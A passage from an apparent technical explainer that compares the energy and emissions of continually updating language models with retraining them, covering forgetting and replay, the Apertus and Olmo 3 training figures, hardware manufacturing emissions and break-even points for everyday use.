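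| Total | 70 trillion | 5.2 trillion |

Retraining from scratch uses about 13 times as much energy as continued training in this example. The ratio falls to about 4 (85 trillion tokens against 20.2 trillion) if the comparison includes the original training, which both options need.

The example also assumes that the developer would retrain as often as it would update. A single retraining after the fourth batch of text would process 19 trillion tokens, only 3.7 times as many as the whole chain of updates, but users would have an increasingly outdated model until then.

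The amount of replay matters much less. Replaying one old token for every new one would raise the chain's total from 5.2 trillion to 8 trillion tokens. The developer would have to replay 16.5 old tokens per new one before the chain's total matched that of the four retrainings.

For the newspaper's 1-billion-parameter model, suppose the first training covered 100 billion tokens and each quarterly update covers 1 billion new tokens and 1 billion old ones. The eleven updates process 22 billion tokens. Retraining each January instead processes 104 billion tokens in the second January and 108 billion in the third, or 212 billion in all. At the chip speed, power and PUE used earlier, the updates need about 260 kilowatt-hours and the retrainings about 2,500. At 153 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, the updates emit about 40 kilograms and the retrainings about 380, even though the updates are more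 frequent.

The energy savings will usually be a little smaller than an estimate based on token counts, because short jobs can use more energy per token and every new version needs fine-tuning and testing.

The biggest assumption is that continued training and starting again produce equally good models. If the updated model is worse, the developer may have to train it for longer or start again, which would shrink or eliminate the saving.

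### Forgetting and the learning rate

Forgetting is the best-known reason why an updated model might be worse. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, an early large-scale comparison of the two methods. They trained a model of about 10 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, an English text collection from 2020, then continued training it on SlimPajama, a 2023 collection that draws on similar sources. They compared it with a model trained from scratch on both collections, 600 billion tokens in all.

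They report the results as loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better and a difference of 0.02 means about 2% in perplexity:

| Model | Tokens needed for the new version | Loss on the Pile | Loss on SlimPajama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, not updated | None | 1.75 | 2.24 | 1.99 |
| Updated without replay | 300 billion | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| Updated with 5% replay | 300 billion | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
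| Retrained from scratch | 600 billion | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

Without replay, the update was no improvement on average, because the model lost as much on the old text as it gained on the new. Using old text for 5% of the update prevented most of that loss and did not measurably reduce what the model learned from SlimPajama. The updated model then came within 0.02 of the retrained one on average. It was slightly better on the new text, but its perplexity on the old text was about 7% higher.

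Replaying old text didn't increase the computation for this update, because Ibrahim and colleagues removed an equal amount of new text. The update took half as much computation as starting again, because the new collection was as big as the old one. The saving was larger in the 15-trillion-token example, where each batch of new text was a fifteenth the size of the original.

How much replay a model needs depends on how different the new text is from the old. In a harder test, Ibrahim and colleagues continued training a much smaller English model, with 405 million parameters, on 200 billion tokens of German. Without replay, its loss on the English text rose from 2.17 to 3.56. With 25% replay (one old token for every three new ones), the English loss was 2.33, and the average loss over both languages matched that of a model retrained on all 500 billion tokens. A year of new English web text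 is much closer to the old text than German is, so a yearly update should need less replay.

The learning rate causes a different problem. Developers usually raise it quickly at the start of training and then lower it gradually, often to a tenth of its peak, so that the model's weights settle at good values. Continuing training at this low final rate changes the weights very little. In Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, a model updated this way forgot the least but was slow to learn German.

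Their remedy was to raise the learning rate again at the start of the update and then lower it. The models learned the new text better but forgot more of the old text, so the method works best with replay. Raising the rate to half or twice its original peak made only a small difference, with a higher peak leading to more learning and more forgetting.

Developers can avoid some of this forgetting by saving a copy of the model before the learning rate falls, continuing from that copy when new text arrives, and lowering the rate only to finish each version for release. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek continued training one of its models from such a copy, on 6 trillion tokens with 30% replay. The model became much better at writing code and kept most of its ability with ordinary language.

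### A decade of monthly updates

Li and colleagues' chain of 113 monthly updates, mentioned earlier, tests whether small losses build up over time, which a single update can't show. The starting model, from May 2013, had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 110 billion tokens of web pages. In the longer version of the experiment, the updates up to July 2024 added another 330 billion tokens, for a total of 440 billion.

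For comparison, Li and colleagues trained seven models of the same size from scratch, each on text from every month up to its cutoff, with cutoffs roughly two years apart. Training all seven took 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as the chain, counting the first model in both totals. Li and colleagues don't estimate the energy, but at the chip speed, power and PUE used for the newspaper's model, the chain would need about 16 megawatt-hours and the seven separate models about 41. At 153 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, the chain would save about 4 tonnes.

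On general web text, this saving cost almost nothing in quality if half of every update was old text and the peak learning rate fell from one update to the next. The table shows how much higher or lower each option's perplexity was than that of the last retrained model, which had seen text from the whole period. Except in the second row, the test text dates from about the same time as the updated model's newest training text:

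| Test text | Monthly updates, no replay | Monthly updates, half old text | Retrained every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, current | −1.1% | +1.6% | +3.8% |
| Web pages, older | +8.5% | −0.2% | −0.3% |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.2% | +7.3% | +5.9% |
| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | +4.6% | +7.7% | +5.8% |
| Mathematics questions | +3.0% | −1.9% | −2.8% |
| NumPy documentation | +7.3% | +4.0% | +0.8% |

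The chain with replay did better than the retrained models on current web pages because it was never more than a month out of date, while the newest retrained model could be almost two years old. On older pages, they performed almost equally well.

Updating does less well in the other rows. Replay helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a library that dates from 1995 and appears often in the older web pages. It hurt with PyTorch, which came out in 2016, because the older pages took up space in each update but contained nothing about it. No single version of the chain was best at everything. Retraining kept its lead on NumPy, on questions about the English language, and on a set of 22 general tests, where the last retrained model scored 50.6 and the chains at most 50.1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no updating method they found beat retraining on every test.

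Without replay, the chain of updated models forgot more of the early web pages every few years. Replaying every past month equally meant that each new month shared a fixed training budget with more and more old ones. By the end, new text made up less than 1% of each update, and the models learned too little from it. Penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for older text reduced forgetting, but much less than replay did.

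A chain of small updates also needed a lower learning rate than Ibrahim and colleagues' single large update. For the monthly updates without replay, the best peak learning rate was a thirtieth of the rate used in the original training. Higher peaks made the models worse on both old and new text. Advice on learning rates from one large update may therefore not apply to a monthly schedule.

The 2.6-fold saving depends on needing new models throughout the period. If a developer already had the 2013 model and wanted only one replacement, in July 2024, training it from scratch would have taken about 220 billion tokens, compared with the 330 billion the chain used to reach the same date. The retrained model would also have been slightly better on most tests. When Li and colleagues gave the chain the same number of tokens as the retrained models, it fell behind them. The chain's advantage is that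 it produced 113 new versions along the way, compared with six from retraining.

### Apertus: one family, both methods

Both experiments used little text by current standards. Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, was trained on far more. For version 1.0, its developers trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. For version 1.5, they continued training the same models, on about 4 trillion more tokens for the 8B model and 2 trillion for the 70B.

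In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) estimate that this continued training used 1.1 gigawatt-hours (a gigawatt-hour is a million kilowatt-hours), against roughly 5 for the original. That suggests a saving of about 4.5 times. The two figures count different things, though, as the earlier report, *Apertus v1 Technical Report* by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), makes clear. All the estimates assume that each chip module, which combines a GPU with a CPU, draws 560 watts:

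| Estimate | What it covers | Million GPU-hours | Gigawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, logged hours | Main run, without failures, downtime or loading | About 6 | 3.4 |
| Version 1.0, published total | 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, with overheads | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Version 1.5, published total | Logged continued training of both models | About 2 | 1.1 |
| Version 1.5, whole project | All GPU-hours allocated to it | 9 | 5.0 |

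The 5 gigawatt-hours for version 1.0 is an estimate of what the run would realistically use once the system was working properly. It also seems to cover only the 70B model. At the speed Hernández-Cano and colleagues report for that model, 723 tokens per second on each GPU, 15 trillion tokens would take 5.8 million GPU-hours, nearly all the logged time. Training the original 8B model at the pace of the later 8B run would have added almost half a gigawatt-hour.

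The 70B model allows a fairer comparison because both reports give enough detail to treat it separately. Its continued training took 1.5 million GPU-hours, excluding a final stage that taught it to handle longer documents. That total includes time lost to starting jobs, saving copies of the model and stalling before failures, so it is comparable to the 8.8 million GPU-hours for version 1.0, which also include overheads. The original run therefore used 5.9 times as many GPU-hours.

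The result is the same without the overheads. At the chip speeds Xu and colleagues list for each stage, training on the 2 trillion tokens would have taken about 1 million GPU-hours, a sixth of the 6 million logged for version 1.0. Based on token counts alone, version 1.0 would have needed 7.5 times as many GPU-hours as the update. The actual saving was smaller because the chips processed fewer tokens per second during the update, especially in its last main stage, when the rate fell to 428 tokens per second per GPU.

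The 5 gigawatt-hours allocated to the whole 1.5 project are not comparable with the 5 for version 1.0 either, because the version 1.0 total leaves out experiments, failed runs and fine-tuning. Concluding from these totals that updating saved nothing would be just as misleading as the 4.5-fold figure.

Nobody measured the 560 watts over the whole run, but that matters less here because both estimates use the figure for the same kind of chip, so most of the error cancels in the ratio. Both versions ran on hydropower, so their emissions from electricity were small. At the 4 grams per kilowatt-hour used for the Finnish models, 5 gigawatt-hours would emit 20 tonnes and 1.1 would emit about 4.4. On the Texas supply used for Olmo 3, at 332 grams per kilowatt-hour, the same difference in electricity would come to roughly 1,300 tonnes.

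### Was Apertus 1.5 equally good?

Apertus is an example of how much energy a large update can use, but nobody trained version 1.5 from scratch, so we can't tell what retraining would have achieved. The developers also taught the models to understand images and audio and to handle documents four times as long, so the update wasn't mainly an attempt to bring them up to date. Text alone made up only about 60% of the 8B model's tokens in the main training stages and 55% of the 70B model's.

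The released models score higher than their predecessors on nearly every test, partly because the developers also changed the fine-tuning. However, they are worse at recalling facts, which would matter to the newspaper. On short factual questions, the 70B model's share of correct answers fell from 27.4% to 23.3%, and the 8B model's fell from 18.8% to 15.2%. Forgetting and the new fine-tuning may both have contributed, but the published results don't separate their effects.

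Version 1.0 had finished training with a low learning rate, and raising it again made the models worse at predicting text until the rate came down at the end of the update. Mixing in images and audio probably made this worse. The 8B model lost about two points on general text tests in the first stage and recovered them in the next. The 70B model declined much less, which fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that larger models forget a little less.

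The first attempt at the 8B update failed. Its developers had doubled the peak learning rate because that had worked better in small experiments, and they had mistakenly left the best English web text, the mathematics and the computer code out of the data. The model's scores on text tests fell and did not recover, so the team discarded the run and started the stage again. Developers can always restart a failed update from the original weights, so a mistake like this wastes much less electricity than one near the end of a run from scratch.

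Part of the saving also came from stopping early. Xu and colleagues trained the 70B model on half the tokens they had planned, to free the machine for the next Apertus pretraining project. They think this is one reason why the 70B model is hardly better than the 8B at understanding images, despite being nearly nine times the size. Training on the full 4 trillion or so tokens at the same pace would have cut the saving from a factor of six to a factor of three.

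### When the old knowledge is the problem

For some purposes an updated model is unsuitable however little energy it uses. Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) built the models in *Time Machine GPT* for researchers who test forecasting methods on past events. If a model used to predict the economy of 2020 from the news of 2019 has been trained on text about the pandemic, its forecast will look better than it could have been at the time.

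Researchers trained twelve models from scratch, one for each year from 2011 to 2022, using only news articles and versions of Wikipedia pages that existed by the end of that year. Each model had 117 million parameters and learned from 2.5 billion tokens.

To test whether continued training could do the same job, Drinkall and colleagues trained the 2022 model further on 1 billion tokens from each earlier year. This moved the model towards the past but didn't erase its knowledge of later events. Forgetting is usually unwanted when a model is updated, but this task needed more of it than the training produced. The models adapted to pre-pandemic years still gave the word "COVID-19" a much higher probability than they should have. In a test of 310 leaders from 154 countries, the adapted models also recognised the names of future national leaders two years before they took office.

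This result rules out working backwards from a newer model, but not a chain that starts in 2011 and moves forward, since no version would have been trained on text from after its own period. Such a chain, with eleven updates of 1 billion tokens each, would have processed 13.5 billion tokens instead of 30 billion. But its later versions would have been trained on more text than its earlier ones. Drinkall and colleagues wanted models that differed only in the period they covered, and separate training runs come closer to that.

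For models of this size, the extra energy use was small. Drinkall and colleagues estimate that all twelve models used 388.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, or about 32 each. Based on token count, the forward chain would have used about 175 kilowatt-hours. The estimate doesn't include testing the models or the several days spent preparing the Wikipedia pages.

The paper's emissions figure contains a small inconsistency. The text gives the carbon intensity of North Carolina's grid as 328 grams per kilowatt-hour, but the calculation uses 342. The published result is 132.8 kilograms, and using 328 would give 127.4, which is 4% lower. The appendix also describes the electricity as the total for all the models and, a few lines later, as the energy for "a single model training". If the second description were right, the twelve models would have used 4,661 kilowatt-hours and emitted about 1.6 tonnes.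 The first description is more likely to be right, because the appendix is meant to calculate the energy for all the models.

The same approach would use far more energy with a large model. Twelve training runs the size of the original Apertus 70B run would use about 60 gigawatt-hours, so a research group that needed models of that size would have a strong reason to build a forward chain and accept the less tidy comparison.

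## What does the figure for a final training run leave out?

The energy savings from continued training were calculated from final training runs, the runs that produce the released weights. Most published emissions figures leave out developers' experiments and failed attempts, the use of other models to generate training text, and hardware manufacturing. For example, *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates about 15,000 tonnes of CO2e for training GPT-4, but excludes development runs, which can make up at least half of a model's total footprint. An update repeats some of these activities and avoids others, so counting their emissions can change which plan has the lowest total.

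### Where Olmo 3's emissions came from

Morrison and colleagues tried to count all the computing behind Olmo 3, plus the manufacture of the chips. They estimate about 12.3 gigawatt-hours of electricity and 4,251 tonnes of CO2e:

| Activity | Tonnes of CO2e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs, all released versions | 647 | 15% |
| Development | 2,757 | 65% |
| Generating training data | 675 | 16% |
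| Manufacturing hardware | 172 | 4% |

Development (experiments, tuning and failed runs) took 82.2% of the GPU-hours, excluding data generation. Its share of the GPUs' energy was slightly lower, at 80.9%. The share varied between stages:

| Stage | GPU-hours, final runs | GPU-hours, development | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285,000 | 2,790,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,000 | 2,419,000 | 97.5% |
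| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,000 | 278,000 | 92.9% |
| Preference training | 2,000 | 65,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,000 | 1,297,000 | 91.8% |

Experiments account for the smallest share of GPU-hours in pretraining because its final runs are so long. In mid-training, the stage most like an update, the developers spent about 39 GPU-hours on experiments for every GPU-hour on the final runs.

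For data generation, the developers used other chips to produce example answers for the later stages and to try out practice problems, so that they could drop the ones that were too easy. This took 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer. The 675-tonne estimate is less certain than the rest because it appears to use the carbon intensity of the wrong state.

### Is Olmo 3 typical?

The same group had already measured development for earlier OLMo models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) put total emissions at 493 tonnes, of which 312 came from final runs, 159 from development and 22 from hardware.

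The 2025 paper put the impact of development at about 50% of that of the final runs, or a third of the two combined. By GPU-hours, development accounted for 680,000 out of 1.65 million, or 41%. The share doubled between the two studies, a bigger rise than the 2026 paper reports, because that paper gives the earlier share as about 50% of total compute. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of stages. Pretraining alone needs one round of experiments, while Olmo 3's stages needed at least six.

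The two totals aren't directly comparable either. The 2025 study counted only the GPUs' power and cooling, without the factor of 1.74 for other computing equipment. Including it would raise the 493 tonnes to about 840 and make Olmo 3's total about five times as large, instead of more than eight times.

Work outside the final run also produced a large share of emissions in older projects. BLOOM is a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, completed in 2022. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, the final run produced about 37% of the project's computing emissions, and earlier training runs, evaluation and other work produced the rest. For the Arabic model Noor, Lakim and colleagues attribute more than half of the project's emissions to pretraining and 35% to other research, storage and staff.

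Companies rarely publish such figures, but their accounts give some indication. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' spending on research computing with the estimated cost of the final runs for their released models. The spending figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents they filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The figure for OpenAI, $5 billion for 2024, is an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

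| Project or company | What the percentage measures | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo models, 2025 study | Emissions from electricity | 66% |
| BLOOM | Emissions from computing | 37% |
| MiniMax | Spending on research computing | 23% |
| Olmo 3, without data generation | Emissions from electricity | 19% |
| Z.ai | Spending on research computing | 12% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending on research computing | 10% |

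The company figures are rough. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the amount of arithmetic, an assumed chip speed and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model and drops to about 12% without that model's family. Research spending also covers work that may never lead to a released model.

The final runs' share of electricity is probably a little higher than their share of spending, because chips often sit idle between experiments, and an idle chip costs as much to rent as a busy one but draws less power. For Olmo 3, the final runs' shares of GPU-hours and energy differed by only about one percentage point.

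An outsider who knows only the emissions from a recent model's final run could reasonably multiply them by four to ten to estimate the total. The multiplier for an update could be far lower or far higher, depending on how much of the earlier work the developer can reuse.

### What an update repeats

A new version usually needs its own fine-tuning and later stages, at a cost that depends on the kind of model. Olmo 3 comes in a reasoning variant, which writes out long working before it answers, and an instruction variant, which answers directly. For the 32-billion-parameter size, the final runs used:

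| Part of the final training | Megawatt-hours |
|---|---|
| Base shared by both variants | 1,515 |
| Later training, reasoning variant | 98 |
| Later training, instruction variant | 6 |

The reasoning variant's later training used 17 times as much electricity, mainly because of reinforcement learning. Generating the trial answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, used 87% of the 98 megawatt-hours.

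If the developer updates this model on 300 billion tokens, a twentieth of its original pretraining text, the continued training takes 61 megawatt-hours at the energy use per token of mid-training. For the reasoning variant, the developer then has to repeat a round of fine-tuning that both variants share (25 megawatt-hours, included in the base figure above) and the variant's own later training. This brings the total to 184 megawatt-hours, three times as much as the continued training alone. The total for the instruction variant is about half that of the reasoning variant.

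Updating a model therefore saves less, relative to retraining it from scratch, when every stage is counted. Pretraining from scratch on the old and new text would take about 25 times as much electricity as the continued training, but retraining the reasoning variant through all the stages takes about 1,684 megawatt-hours, only nine times as much as updating it. A shorter round of reinforcement learning might be enough for an update, but we can't tell from Olmo 3's figures, which come from building the models once.

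Training data is easier to reuse. Most practice problems in mathematics and programming stay valid, although the developer may have to recheck which ones are too easy for the updated model. The developer also has to replace example answers with outdated details, such as the name of a previous prime minister or an old version of a software library.

The need for new experiments is the hardest part to predict. A routine update can reuse the previous one's learning rate, proportion of old text and fine-tuning settings, but a version with new abilities may need much more experimentation. The Apertus 1.5 project, which added images and audio, was allocated about 4.5 times as many GPU-hours as its logged continued training used.

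Some evidence suggests that developers still need experiments even when they know which methods work. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, since they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax's figures fit this expectation, but Z.ai's don't. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that copying isn't enough to eliminate spending on experiments, because such companies still spend much more on them than on final runs. A quarterly update should need fewer experiments than copying another company's methods, since the developer is repeating its own method on its own model.

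### Eleven updates, with and without experiments

Figures from real training runs of Olmo 3, which comes in two sizes, can illustrate the newspaper's choice. Suppose a developer trains the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and updates it every quarter for three years, on 300 billion tokens each time. The first training takes 324 megawatt-hours. Each of the eleven updates takes about 27 megawatt-hours, with 15 for continued training, 3 for the shared fine-tuning and 9 for the later stages. Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model once instead takes 1,613 megawatt-hours.

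Development at Olmo 3's share of energy multiplies the electricity for a run by 5.2. The result depends on which runs need it:

| Which runs need new experiments | Small model with eleven updates | Larger model, trained once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 616 MWh | 1,613 MWh |
| The first update only | 729 MWh | 1,613 MWh |
| Every update | 1,853 MWh | 1,613 MWh |
| Every run, including the first training of each model | 3,225 MWh | 8,446 MWh |

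With no new experiments, the small model and its updates use less than 40% as much electricity as the larger model. If every update needs as much development as Olmo 3 did, they use 15% more. On the Texas supply, at 332 grams per kilowatt-hour, the small model goes from emitting 331 tonnes less than the larger one to emitting 80 tonnes more. (These figures leave out everyday use and any difference in quality.)

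Counting experiments changes the ranking only when the updates need them and the larger model doesn't. This could happen if the developer trains the larger model with a published recipe but has to work out for itself how to update the small one. In that case, the two plans use equal amounts of electricity when each update needs about 91 megawatt-hours of experiments, or 3.4 times the electricity used by its own final runs. If development adds the same proportion to every run, the small model still uses less electricity.

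The second row seems the most realistic for routine updates. Continued training needs some settings that the developer can't take from the original run, as the Apertus team found when its first attempt failed. But the developer shouldn't have to find them again every three months.

A fixed percentage is also a crude way to estimate the energy used in development. The number of experiments depends on how many decisions the developer makes, and a short run can involve as many as a long one. At mid-training's ratio of 39 to 1, one update would need nearly 600 megawatt-hours of experiments, and the third update would take the small model's total above the larger model's. A developer is unlikely to do that much testing every quarter, but might for an update that changes the kind of data the model learns from.

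### How manufacturing emissions are shared out

To assign part of a chip's manufacturing emissions to a training run, analysts divide the total by the hours the chip will work:

grams per chip-hour = manufacturing emissions ÷ (hours in its lifetime × share of time in use)

Researchers estimate a training run's share of the emissions from manufacturing its hardware by dividing those emissions by the hardware's expected hours of use, then multiplying by the run's chip-hours. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) used this method in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*. NVIDIA published no figures for its chips at the time, so they used a lower bound of 150 kilograms for each of a server's eight GPUs, plus 2,500 kilograms for the server itself, based on a similar server. Assuming a six-year life and 85% use, the total comes to 10.4 grams per GPU-hour.

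BLOOM's final training run accounted for 50.5 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, about twice the 24.7 tonnes from the GPUs' electricity alone, calculated at their rated power. Another 14.6 tonnes came from the power that the servers, network and cooling used even when the training program wasn't running. The remaining 11.2 tonnes were the run's share of the emissions from manufacturing the hardware, based on the 1.08 million GPU-hours it took.

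Olmo 3's hardware figure uses the same inputs. One server and eight GPUs come to 3,700 kilograms, or 463 per GPU. Morrison and colleagues spread this over four years of constant use, which gives 13 grams per GPU-hour. They applied the same rate to the AMD chips on Frontier, counting each half of a chip as a separate GPU.

They also write that GPU manufacturers still don't disclose manufacturing impacts, but NVIDIA began to do so in 2025. NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives 1,312 kilograms of CO2 equivalent for a board with eight H100s, or 164 per GPU. Memory accounts for 42% of the total. The study, which outside reviewers checked, covers everything from raw materials to final assembly but leaves out the rest of the server. For the newer B200, NVIDIA gives 2,274 kilograms per board, or 284 per GPU. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026) report in *The Rising Unsustainability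 of AI Graphics Cards Production* that Google has also published an assessment of some of its TPU chips.

Replacing the old 150 kilograms with NVIDIA's 164 would barely change Olmo 3's hardware figure, but independent estimates for the same chip are higher. Morand and colleagues' model gives 225 kilograms for an H100, mostly because it assigns more emissions to memory. Part of that gap arises because their memory figure matches a card with 96 gigabytes, while NVIDIA's board has 80 per GPU. For 80 gigabytes, their formula gives a total of about 197 kilograms. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, uses 885.5 kilograms for an H100 with its share of the server, and warns that the figure could be wrong by at least a factor of two.

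The equipment around the chips and the assumed lifetime make a large difference as well:

| Cluster | What the figure covers | Assumed life | Grams per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Servers and GPUs | 6 years, 85% in use | 10.4 |
| Olmo 3 | Servers and GPUs | 4 years, always in use | 13 |
| Lucie 7B | Servers, GPUs, storage, power equipment and cooling | 10 years for servers and GPUs, 88% in use | 15.5 |
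| Kuma | Servers, GPUs, storage, network and spare parts | 6 years, always in use | 23 |

Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026), in *Green500*, assessed Kuma, a cluster of H100s at the Swiss university EPFL. Its manufacturing emissions come to about 1,210 kilograms per GPU. Over ten years at Lucie 7B's level of use, its rate would drop from 23 grams to 16. Léobet and colleagues chose ten years for Lucie 7B because the Jean Zay supercomputer's operators move older machines to lighter work after five or six years. A company that replaces its chips every three or four years couldn't justify assuming a ten-year life.

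This uncertainty matters little for a model trained in Texas. Electricity for an H100-hour there emits about 415 grams, so manufacturing adds 3% at Olmo 3's rate and 6% at Kuma's. On Finnish hydropower, electricity for the same hour emits only 5 grams, and manufacturing accounts for most of the footprint. With manufacturing included at Olmo 3's rate of 13 grams per hour, training in Texas emits about 24 times as much as training on Finnish hydropower, rather than 83 times.

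Saving electricity can increase total emissions when manufacturing is counted. When Richart and colleagues limited Kuma's GPUs to 450 watts, a standard test calculation used 20% less energy but ran 11% slower. Slower GPUs need more hours for the same job, and each hour adds a share of the emissions from making them. On the Swiss grid, emissions per calculation were therefore lowest at 500 watts, although the GPUs used the least energy at 450.

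Manufacturing emissions rarely change which of two plans on the same chips emits more, because they add the same amount to every chip-hour. They can matter if a developer buys new hardware partway through a chain of updates. NVIDIA calculates that a B200 board has 24% lower manufacturing emissions per unit of computation than an H100 board, because it does much more computation over its lifetime. A developer that scraps working H100s to switch loses some of that benefit, because the emissions from making the H100s are then spread over fewer hours.

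## When does a larger model's everyday use outweigh the updates it avoids?

Training the larger Olmo 3 model used less electricity than training the small one and updating it eleven times, if every update needed extensive experiments. Everyday use can reverse that result, because the larger model normally uses more electricity for each answer.

### Energy per request

A model first processes all the prompt's tokens together (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). A larger model needs more arithmetic per token in both phases. During decoding, the chip also has to fetch the weights from memory again for each new token, and a larger model has more weights to fetch.

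On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes energy estimates that MIT Technology Review reporters obtained for two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The version with 8 billion parameters used 114 joules (0.03 watt-hours) per response, and the version with 405 billion used 6,706 joules (1.9 watt-hours). The larger version therefore used about 59 times as much energy per response, with about 51 times as many parameters.

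Popular chatbots fall between the two. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) cites company figures of 0.24 watt-hours for a typical text request to Google's Gemini and 0.34 for an average ChatGPT request. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimates that a typical GPT-4o request uses about 0.3 watt-hours.

### Sparse models, batches and long answers

A model's size is only a rough guide to how much energy it uses. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the GPU energy of 46 models on H100 and B200 chips and found several other factors that can matter as much as size.

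Energy use also depends on whether the model is a mixture of experts, also called a sparse model. An ordinary Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters used 3.56 times as much energy per token as a sparse one with 30 billion, of which 3 billion are active at a time. The inactive parameters still take up memory, though. A sparse version with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, used more energy than the 32-billion model because it needed more GPUs to hold all its parameters.

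Energy use per answer also depends on how many requests the server handles together. In a batch, the chip fetches the weights once for all the requests, and larger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. A newspaper with 10,000 questions a day gets one about every nine seconds, so its own server would rarely have a full batch. A larger model shared by thousands of customers could use less energy per answer than a small one that sits mostly idle. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues write in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* that public estimates often overlook how efficiently large services run.

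Answer length affects energy use the most. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model used an average of 95 joules per reply in conversation and 2,192 joules when reasoning through a problem. The reasoning answers were 11 times as long, and each token took twice as much energy because long answers fill the memory and leave room for fewer requests in a batch. A small model that reasons at length can easily use more energy than a larger one that answers directly.

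### The break-even point

Suppose the small model takes S kilowatt-hours to train and each of its K updates takes u. The larger model takes L to train and has no updates. Each request takes a on the small model and b on the larger one. After N requests, the totals are:

small model = S + Ku + aN

larger model = L + bN

The larger model uses less electricity as long as L + bN is below S + Ku + aN. Rearranging gives the number of requests at which it loses its advantage:

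N < (S + Ku − L) ÷ (b − a)

This holds only if b is greater than a and the fraction's numerator is positive. If the numerator is zero or negative, avoiding the updates doesn't make up for the larger model's training, and the small model has the lower total from the first request. If b is smaller than a, as it could be for a sparse model, heavy use favours the larger model.

For Olmo 3 with experiments at every update, the training totals given earlier make the top of the fraction 1,853 − 1,613, or 240 megawatt-hours. The Qwen 3 measurements can stand in for the larger model's energy per request, with the factors of 1.74 and 1.2 used for Olmo 3 to cover the rest of the data centre. For the 7-billion model, assume that energy is proportional to size:

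| Type of answer | Larger model, per request | Small model, per request | Break-even | Requests a day over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, about 630 tokens | 0.055 Wh | 0.012 Wh | 5.6 billion requests | 5.1 million |
| Reasoning, about 7,000 tokens | 1.27 Wh | 0.28 Wh | 240 million requests | 220,000 |

The second row applies here because these are Olmo 3's reasoning models. At the newspaper's 10,000 questions a day, the larger model needs only 11 megawatt-hours more for three years of answers and keeps nearly all its energy advantage. At a million a day, it needs about 1,090 megawatt-hours more. The totals are then roughly 3,000 megawatt-hours for the larger model and 2,160 for the small one, so the small model uses less energy overall, the reverse of the result based on training alone.

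The proportional assumption is the weakest part of this calculation. If the small model used 50% of the larger model's energy per request instead of 22%, the break-even would rise to about 380 million requests. With routine updates, though, the small model also used less electricity for training, so its total would be lower at any level of use.

The result is different for a newspaper that downloads both models and counts only the electricity it adds. S and L then drop out, and the break-even is Ku ÷ (b − a). A comparison that used this boundary but left out everyday use favoured BERTweet-large over the updated Twitter models. The larger Llama model uses 1.83 watt-hours more per response than the smaller one, so avoiding a single 27-megawatt-hour update (the figure for Olmo 3's small model) offsets the extra electricity for about 15 million responses, more than the 11 million the newspaper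 would generate in three years. For a low-traffic user, downloading even a very large model could therefore take less electricity than maintaining a small one, provided its answers were still good enough.

### Small and large models in use

Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023), in *Power Hungry Processing*, made an early systematic comparison of models in use. They ran 88 models on ten tasks, sending requests one at a time to an A100 GPU and tracking the energy with CodeCarbon. On science questions whose answers were in a given text, the most efficient task-specific models emitted 0.3 grams of CO2e per 1,000 requests, while general-purpose models emitted about 10 grams. The gap was proportionally smaller for summaries, at 4 to 10 grams for task-specific models and 20 to 30 for general-purpose ones, because both kinds had to write text.

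Developers can save training energy by building one general-purpose model instead of several specialised ones. Luccioni and colleagues warn that everyday use can reverse that saving, as in the Olmo 3 example.

They also supply all the inputs for a break-even within one family, the BLOOMz models:

| Model | Training and fine-tuning | Energy per 1,000 requests | Requests until use equals training |
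|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMz-560M | 11,048 kWh | 0.054 kWh | 205 million |
| BLOOMz-1B | 18,133 kWh | 0.062 kWh | 292 million |
| BLOOMz-3B | 28,876 kWh | 0.073 kWh | 396 million |
| BLOOMz-7B | 59,257 kWh | 0.104 kWh | 593 million |

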